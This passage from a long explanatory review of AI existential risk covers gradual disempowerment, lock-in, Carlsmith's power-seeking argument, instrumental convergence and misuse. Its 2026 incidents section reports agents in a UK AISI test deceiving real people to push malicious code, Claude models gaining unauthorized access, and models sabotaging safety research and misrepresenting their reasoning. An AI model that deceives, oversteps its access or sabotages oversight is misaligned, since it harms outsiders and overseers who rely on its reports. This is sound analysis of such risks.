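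The decisive and accumulative pathways differ in three ways. A decisive catastrophe has one source, whereas an accumulative one begins with many AI systems causing local problems. A superintelligence could affect every part of society at once, but smaller disruptions spread through particular connections, for example from financial markets to employment and then to politics. Finally, a decisive catastrophe accelerates in one direction, while an accumulative one may include partial recoveries.

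Whether small harms add up depends on how quickly society recovers between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's capacity to cope with trouble starts at 100 points, each disruption removes 10, and the country regains 4 points a year. If disruptions come every three years, the country recovers fully each time. If they come every two years, it regains only 8 of the 10 points it loses each time, so after 60 years its capacity has fallen to 40. Although the disruptions never grew larger, the country can no longer withstand a shock that removes 50 points, which it could have survived at the start.

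Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but the accumulative hypothesis still needs evidence about what would prevent rebuilding.

She also responds to the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. In her view, the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms in different areas combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which early signs would show that society was close to a critical threshold.

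Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both are slow. Kasirzadeh's pathway ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, whereas Kulveit's could end with the economy still growing, and there might be no particular day on which people lost control. The lack of a clear turning point does not fit easily with Toby Ord's view, which Kasirzadeh quotes, that an existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event". The event could be the moment when people lost their last realistic chance of regaining control, but they might be unable to identify that moment even afterward.

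### What could make an order last

A loss of control becomes permanent through lock-in. *What is lock-in?* quotes a broad definition: a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time. It also describes a narrower definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, which requires a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-maker. If that decision-maker is an AGI whose values never change, those values are locked in.

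Many past regimes tried to last forever, but all of them failed or changed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) groups the causes into foreign intervention, the aging and death of rulers, technological or social changes that favored new values, and opposition from within. A regime that relied on AGI might escape all of these. If it covered the whole world, no foreign power could intervene. AI systems need not grow old, and they could watch for new technologies or movements that threatened the regime. Suitably designed AI guards might also stay loyal to a dictator in situations where human guards would change sides.

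*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would have to store a record of its goals, carry them out faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Storing the record is the easiest part, because computers can keep several copies and use them to correct errors.

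A regime would have to be extremely stable to keep control permanently. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have about an even chance of surviving for 69 years. For an even chance of surviving for a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to average about 1 in 1.4 million. No human government has come close to this, so the case for lock-in depends on AI removing nearly every ordinary cause of failure.

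An institution's values may be harder to interpret faithfully than to store. A perfect copy of a constitution doesn't settle what it means in a situation its writers never imagined. If an AGI's values are mixed in with everything else it has learned, as human values seem to be, new experiences might also change them. The institution could compare its AGI systems with stored original versions, but those versions might not understand a changed world well enough to judge it.

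Supporters of the idea of lock-in acknowledge large uncertainties. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several developments with extremely persistent effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. Forethought's summary for general readers, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, is "not very confident" that such events will occur.

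These arguments also do not fit gradual disempowerment well. An institution that lasts a million years probably needs someone to design it for that purpose, whereas in Kulveit's account nobody is in charge and competition keeps changing everything. Such a world would not be locked in on Riedel's definition, but it could be on the broader one, because one feature can persist while everything around it changes. For example, horses have not regained their place in transport in a century of new vehicles, although nobody has tried to keep them out. People might similarly stay powerless in a world that otherwise changed quickly. But people, unlike horses, can understand what is happening and organize against it, so this kind of lock-in is less secure than one that an institution enforces.

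### Scales for loss of control

"Loss of control" can refer to much smaller problems. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting around one of its own safeguards technically counts. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, uses the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three degrees of loss of control. It grades events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and uses economic damage to measure both.

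| Degree | Description | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Less than about $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | At least $1.4 billion, but short of an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | An existential catastrophe; the graph puts this near $550 trillion, for illustration only |

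The lower cut-off comes from a 2011 US government assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They found no published way to put a number on an existential catastrophe.

The scale used by Stix and colleagues separates a faulty coding assistant from a disaster, which helps with emergency planning, but it is poorly suited to measuring permanent disempowerment. Their report excludes human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". Like the dollar thresholds in laws and company policies, the scale would not capture people's loss of influence if the economy kept growing.

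Persistence, the difficulty of interrupting a harm, also differs from permanence. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. An event could therefore be easy to interrupt but leave irreparable damage. In practice, they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a case that is high on one and low on the other. Gradual disempowerment might begin as such a case, with mild effects that are already hard to reverse, and none of the three degrees describes it.

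### Whether owners, voters and courts would adapt

Jedlička objects that the accounts by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In the example of the country losing a point a year, the decline would stop if the government noticed it and raised recovery from 4 points a year to 5. A forecast that assumes nobody will respond is likely to be too pessimistic.

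The researcher Tom Davidson makes a more detailed case for adaptation in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to owners, who could use AI advisers to invest it. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it and give the proceeds to people. Davidson expects wealth to become much more concentrated but to remain in human hands.

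In a reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's group argued that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. This matters more when people can't work, because, like pensioners, they can't earn back what they lose. Ownership can also become nominal. Britain's tax office, for example, collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say in how it is collected or spent. Another participant objected that British kings hardly lost their power unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If people would fight as hard to keep control from AI systems, the process would look more like an open struggle than a gradual drift.

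Whether people resist could depend on how quickly control shifts to AI systems. Suppose that AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth for their own purposes, and people control the rest. If the AI systems' wealth grows by 6% a year and people's by 5%, the two become equal after about 485 years. If the rates are 20% and 10%, it takes about 53 years. In the second case, people would be more than 150 times richer by then, and many of them might therefore see no reason to resist.

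Voters and workers have often resisted new technology. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent union action by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. However, the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. These cases suggest that resistance works best before AI has replaced the people resisting, so they have reason to act early.

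Differences between countries may do more to prevent a permanent loss of control. Disempowerment has to be global to count as an existential catastrophe, but Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. A country that kept human control could show others how to regain theirs. It could also fall behind economically and come under pressure to copy the others, so diversity protects people only if the more cautious countries can withstand that pressure.

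Courts could order a government or company to restore a human decision-maker, as in the bus route example. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain what the law is. If judges did the same, they would be relying on AI systems for advice about whether AI systems had too much power. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their rulings, so they are a strong safeguard only while other institutions obey them.

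Davidson thinks the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would be the hardest group to disempower, because they are few enough to coordinate and would want honest advice about threats to their own position. He therefore finds it more plausible that a few people would concentrate power than that everyone would be disempowered. Another member of Kulveit's group replied that leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems take over afterward. Leaders who refused could lose out to those who accepted.

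*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment by how much influence humanity has, without specifying how that influence must be divided, so the definition doesn't fully settle whether a world controlled by a few hundred people counts as disempowered. Humans would still be in charge, but nearly everyone would be as powerless as if AI systems were in charge.

### Whether aligned AI would protect people

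If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them keep it. Davidson therefore argues that gradual disempowerment requires a middling degree of alignment, in which AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve human interests either. He doubts that this state would last, because developers could set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. He guesses that a future in which alignment is technically solved but all humans are still disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power in the hands of a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

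Kulveit and those who agree with him reply that whether aligned AI would keep people in control depends on whom it is aligned with. A government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution while no official or citizen had any real say in what the state did. If the systems served one president personally, the country would have moved toward dictatorship. An AI system that does what its owner wants can also help the owner win a race that leaves everyone worse off.

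Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In this scenario, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop selling the more truthful ones, and warnings sound like political attacks. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on a large scale. His strongest reason is that AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects.

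*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs that users' beliefs, values or actions were becoming less their own. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed potential for this, the highest rate of any topic. The potential was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Cases where the harm seemed to have happened were rarer, but even a low rate affects many people when so many use AI.

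These findings show that some people let AI systems make personal judgments for them. They don't show that society is losing control, because people can stop using an assistant and institutions may be unaffected. The low rate for software is only mildly reassuring, because a programmer who delegates a task may still think independently while the employer learns to manage without programmers. Gradual disempowerment is mainly about employers needing people less.

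### Prosperity without power

Even if people permanently lost control, the result might not be an existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes a separate premise that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to civilization, and acknowledges that people could question it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many cases of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

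Davidson even thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent and may come to look like ten-year-olds insisting on making a country's big decisions. On this view, people who never regained control might have lost nothing they needed.

Under Greaves's expected-value test, the disagreement over whether permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe depends on how likely AI systems are to govern well. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 100 units, extinction is worth 0, and an expected loss of at least half the future's value counts as an existential catastrophe. If AI systems take permanent control and govern well, the future is worth 95. If they keep people comfortable but waste nearly everything else, it is worth 20. With an 80% chance that they govern well, the expected value is 80 units,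 so the loss is 20 and the handover is not an existential catastrophe. With a 30% chance, the expected value is 42.5 units, so the loss is 57.5 and the handover is an existential catastrophe.

People's comfort when they hand over control is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is acceptable. People without power can't insist that their comfort continue, and they can't correct the AI systems' mistakes about what makes a future good. If they could take control back, a bad result might last only until they noticed it. Davidson's optimism is a reason to delegate many decisions to well-tested systems, but a much weaker reason to make the delegation irreversible.

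Some people would also object to the 95 units because they value self-government for its own sake, much as an adult might refuse a guardian who made better decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that classifying disempowerment as existential involves moral judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who thinks a future is good only if people choose it for themselves could call a world of prosperous but powerless people an existential catastrophe, even if the AI systems never made a mistake.

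## The argument that AI systems would seek power

The argument is that some AI systems would try to take control from people, because power helps with almost any goal. It is older and better known than Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking and review it as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a leading version in 2021, while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

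### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand how gaining power over people and the world would affect those plans. A system could qualify without being AGI, because it needs to excel at only some of these tasks.

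The argument covers the years up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six estimates gives his probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
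| 3. APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

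The first number is a forecast of technical progress, and Carlsmith invites readers to replace it with their own. His doubts about the second mostly concern whether planning and strategic awareness are as useful as they seem, since collections of narrow, specialized systems might perform most of the same tasks.

The third premise is the most complicated. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if a problem with its objectives causes it to do something its designers didn't intend. A trading program that steals money is misaligned, while one that loses money by misjudging a stock is only bad at trading.

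Misaligned systems are hard to avoid partly because developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. An AI system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Training also selects systems by their performance and does not directly control what they are trying to do. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also developed the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

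Carlsmith still thought the third premise less likely than not. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would behave well in every physically possible situation, but developers only need it to behave well in the situations it actually meets. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. Tests should reveal many of the remaining problems before release, unless the system hides them. To hide them, it would have to care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from it, and deceive people who were looking for deception.

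The damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid a loss that large. But developers vary widely in how cautious they are, and he expects the less responsible ones to put pressure on the rest.

People might regain control even after a disaster on that scale. High-profile nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and a frightening AI failure could provoke a stronger reaction. Carlsmith thinks efforts to regain control could still fail if AI capabilities grew too fast for anyone to learn from failures, or if safe systems cost so much more than risky ones that cautious developers fell behind. Misaligned systems might also behave well long after release, until an attempt to gain power was worth the risk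 of being caught.

The 95% estimate for the last premise applies only to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right choice, as long as people make it knowingly.

### How much the answer depends on each premise

Because the result is a product, raising a premise to certainty makes the most difference where the original number was low.

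| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 numbers | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premises 1 and 2 both rise to 100% | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 4% | 0.5% |
| Premise 6 falls from 95% to 50% | 2.7% |
| All six premises are 90% | 53% |

Someone who revises the probability of one premise should often revise others too. If alignment turned out to be much harder than Carlsmith thought, large failures would also be more likely and harder to correct. Raising the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 to 80%, 80% and 60% gives an overall estimate of 19%, nearly four times the original, although none of the three probabilities more than doubles.

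Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on the 5% estimate. With low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew the earlier answer. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one involving a system that scientists built out of curiosity.

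In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for each premise. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2021 one, because it has no end date and isn't limited to power-seeking. He was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and said the company itself had a serious chance of playing a part in such a catastrophe.

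### Why many goals make power useful

The third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, and both could benefit from more computing power.

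Carlsmith illustrates a simple version of power-seeking with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for handling objects, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The experiment shows that agents can discover that resources are useful without being told. It is weaker evidence about whether developers could prevent this, because OpenAI wasn't trying to.

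Instrumental convergence is a claim about what usually happens, so it allows exceptions. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. The system is misaligned and might do serious harm, but it isn't seeking power in the relevant sense unless it also does something like resisting engineers who try to take back control of the grid. Developers might manage to train systems that never consider seeking power, even if the systems' goals are somewhat wrong. Carlsmith hopes so but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to plan in it while consistently overlooking one of the most useful things it could do.

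Many people show little interest in power, which might suggest that intelligent planners needn't seek it. Carlsmith replies that most people have little chance of getting much power and would have to sacrifice a lot to try. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, even though few try to found a billion-dollar company. If this is right, people seek little power partly because of their circumstances, and a much more capable agent would be in different circumstances.

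### Useful, sought and obtained

Thorstad argues that most discussions of instrumental convergence move too quickly from claiming that power would help agents achieve their goals to claiming that agents will pursue it. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as most people who want a raise don't want to rule the world.

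An example with invented numbers shows how wide the first gap can be. An AI system has a 60% chance of completing its task, which would rise to 90% if it seized its company's computers, so power would be useful to it. But if the company would shut it down after a failed attempt, leaving the task unfinished, trying makes sense only if the attempt would succeed more than two-thirds of the time, since two-thirds of 90% is 60%. If the system also has some concern for people, and counts harming them as equivalent to losing 40 percentage points of its chance at the task, even a certain success would be worth only 50 points. That is less than the 60 it has without trying, so it would never try.

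The same numbers illustrate Carlsmith's worry about systems that behave well for a while. Without the concern for people, the system would leave the computers alone when its chance of seizing them was 50% and try to seize them when the chance reached 70%. Anyone who had watched it only before then might have thought it cared about people.

Carlsmith thinks it far from certain that an AI system that tried to take control of the world would succeed. It would face opposition from governments, companies and other AI systems, in a world whose infrastructure people built for their own use. A failed attempt could still do enough damage to satisfy the fourth premise but not the fifth.

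### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. In their model, which Thorstad examines in detail, an agent moves between states and gets a reward that depends on the state it is in. Its power in a given state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might turn out to have:

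Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the value of the best plan that starts in state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because power is about the future. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. If one state offers copies of all the futures that another offers, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favor the first state as the second. For example, a patient agent might be able to end up in any of ten places, where one is permanent shutdown and the agent can reach the other nine only by staying on. If we assign ten different rewards to these places at random, shutdown gets the highest reward 10% of the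 time, so the agent does better by staying on in the other 90%.

One of Thorstad's objections uses an example called Dreamland. The single shutdown state is replaced with 99 harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. With random rewards, the best state is now in Dreamland 99 times out of 108, or about 92% of the time. If the theorem predicted behavior, developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that counting sheep forever is much the same as being switched off, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

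Thorstad also objects that training doesn't assign values at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Listing a hundred other crimes that he might commit against her wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

Even if the theorem did predict that agents would resist shutdown, that would fall far short of showing that they would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

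These objections seem right about the theorem. It shows what agents with random goals would tend to do, so it is informative about real AI systems only to the extent that training leaves their goals close to random.

### Whether training could produce bad enough goals

The informal case for power-seeking relies on training going wrong as it did with the circling boat and the hoarded keys, and doesn't require goals to be random. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in these ways but doubts that it does so to the degree the argument requires. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not worrying. A catastrophe would require a system that cared far too little about human disempowerment, or that wanted something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

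The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which declined and explained why giving people tumors would be wrong. He argues that systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing understand instructions too well to make such mistakes, and that many of the published examples of goals going wrong involve very simple systems.

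Carlsmith's report already contained a reply to this. He expected advanced AI systems to understand what people want, because that understanding is part of being capable. The hard part is getting them to pursue what people want for its own sake. Con artists, for example, often understand their victims very well but don't act in their interest. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence that it understands what people want, but weaker evidence of what it would do during a long and frustrating task.

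Thorstad also sets a higher standard than Carlsmith's argument needs. He asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, and his fifth is about their combined effect. Many systems that each took a limited amount of power might together disempower people, although this would be harder if they were competing with one another.

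Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the strong claim. The claim could still have a fair chance of being true. Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises 40% each, so he didn't think he had established them either. The criticism is more serious for anyone who expects building advanced AI to result in catastrophic power-seeking.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

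Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do treat it that way in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book is about artificial superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they write that if anyone builds it with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

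The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts its argument from the way developers make AI. Its researchers describe modern systems as "grown, not crafted", because engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers and don't choose what each number does. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's case in several steps: AI won't stop at human ability, a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, those goals would very probably be wrong, and a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

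The second step doesn't depend on what companies intend to build. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so a system that can do one can do the other. For the later steps, *The Problem* argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. Being unable to predict its goals is therefore no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones.

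Carlsmith's argument depends on six uncertain premises all being true. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is the default outcome and that avoiding it would require a long chain of things to go right. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. To get 90% from Carlsmith's last four premises alone, their probabilities would have to average more than 97%, and those premises lead only to disempowerment, which people might survive.

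The claim about most possible goals has the same weakness as the theorem, since developers don't pick goals at random. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that training could still fail to produce a safe goal. If only a few goals are safe and engineers can't target them precisely, a near miss might be no better than a distant one. This worry is reasonable, but people disagree about how bad a near miss would be. In a November 2025 essay, summarized on his podcast, *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, much as an employee can be trustworthy without sharing the employer's deepest values.

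Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence and isn't. They are not neutral, since they were responding to critics who say their own AI work will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair to the extent that the book's argument depends on analogy and general reasoning about systems nobody has built. *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk, notes that many AI safety researchers worry about AI systems forming their own goals but do not accept the rest of MIRI's worldview.

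### The incidents of 2026

For years, the standard examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal came from games and simulations. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people during one of its tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared two simulated computer networks by giving agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve on each. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI counted 19 separate actions, across 10 of the runs, in which an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organizations.

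| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized action | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people to win approval for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

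Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did it to complete the challenge, which was difficult and sometimes seemed impossible to solve legitimately because of faulty instructions. But this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because an agent also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and until then it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

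Nine runs out of 43 (21%) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave badly. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because that agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

The model's beliefs also matter. If Mythos 5 thought that the people were part of the exercise, it was mistaken and may not have been indifferent to harming anyone. AISI reported mixed evidence on this and couldn't say for certain when the model understood that its actions had real effects.

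The incident still bears on Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. His conversation with GPT-4o showed how a model answers a question about a drastic plan, whereas AISI saw what a newer model did during a hard task. Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people despite its alignment training. The case doesn't show that the model wanted power or cared nothing for people in general, and some safeguards were off. But it is a reason to judge models by their conduct on long tasks as well as their answers to hypothetical questions.

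Shortly before, on July 30, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). According to Anthropic, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. These incidents are weaker evidence of bad goals than AISI's, because the model had good reason to think the systems it accessed were not real.

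AISI has also tested whether models would undermine research on AI safety. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and its outputs were significantly more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. But AISI can't rule out that models behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Which premises the evidence affects

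Some of Carlsmith's premises are easier to test than others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches them to narrower claims, such as that AI systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from deployment. AISI's concern that models might recognize its tests involves the same kind of awareness.

The incidents are strong evidence for much of the first premise. Agents worked toward a goal over many steps, recognized that a human reviewer stood in their way and tried to influence that person. The incidents didn't show that any model outperforms the best humans at a task that brings real power, but APS systems seem much closer than they did in 2021. Leading companies are openly trying to build systems that pursue goals, so the second premise already had strong support and the incidents add little to it. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's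 other numbers would double the 5% to about 10%.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Alignment training didn't stop Mythos 5 from attacking outsiders, which suggests that reliable good behavior is hard to produce. Opus 4.7's better behavior in the sabotage tests suggests that developers can make progress, unless the model was mostly reacting to being tested. The premise also concerns systems that people would be tempted to deploy. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, so the company was already treating it with some caution.

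The incidents are relevant to the fourth premise because they show unintended behavior that resembles power-seeking. The agents sought access and influence as a means to something else, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they sought only enough to finish one task, and none tried to break out of the secure test environment or attack AISI's own systems. No harm was found, so the incidents are also very far from $1 trillion in damage.

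The sixth premise is unaffected, since it concerns how good a future without human control would be. The evidence on the fifth is slight and mildly encouraging. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, and it is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. iTnews reports that it has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. But the unauthorized activity had begun three days before anyone noticed, and AISI says that several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was paying attention.

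## The argument that people would use AI to cause catastrophe

An AI system that never sought power could still do enormous harm by obeying a dangerous person. Better alignment helps only partly, because a perfectly obedient system would help terrorists too. People might use such systems to kill on a large scale or to take over a state, and governments might go to war over who controls them.

### Intent, ability, access and defense

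Very few people have both the desire to cause mass harm and the expertise to do it. The general argument for worrying about misuse is that AI could give the expertise to people who already have the desire. Learning a science normally takes years, during which a student gains a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. An AI system could supply some of the knowledge without those restraints.

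The argument depends on four things, which multiply together:

Expected successful attacks per year = people with the intent × share with the ability × share with access × share that defenses fail to stop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in any given year want to carry out a mass attack. One in 1,000 of them has the ability, one in 10 of those can get what the attack requires, and defenses fail one time in 20. On average, one attack would succeed every 200 years. If AI gave the ability to one in 100, one would succeed every 20 years. If defenses then failed only one time in 200, the rate would return to one every 200 years.

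AI may affect intent least. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). That judgment concerns cyberattacks, and for other kinds of harm, some people who would never have attempted a hopeless plan might attempt it if AI made it look feasible.

Access includes both the AI system's help and everything else an attack needs. Developers can restrict the AI system's help. Anthropic, for example, filters dangerous requests, allows exemptions only for trusted users and tries to prevent theft of its models. These measures don't restrict the use of a capable model that anyone can download from another developer. Defense includes police work, public health and secure software, and AI can strengthen it too.

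### A trial with 153 novices

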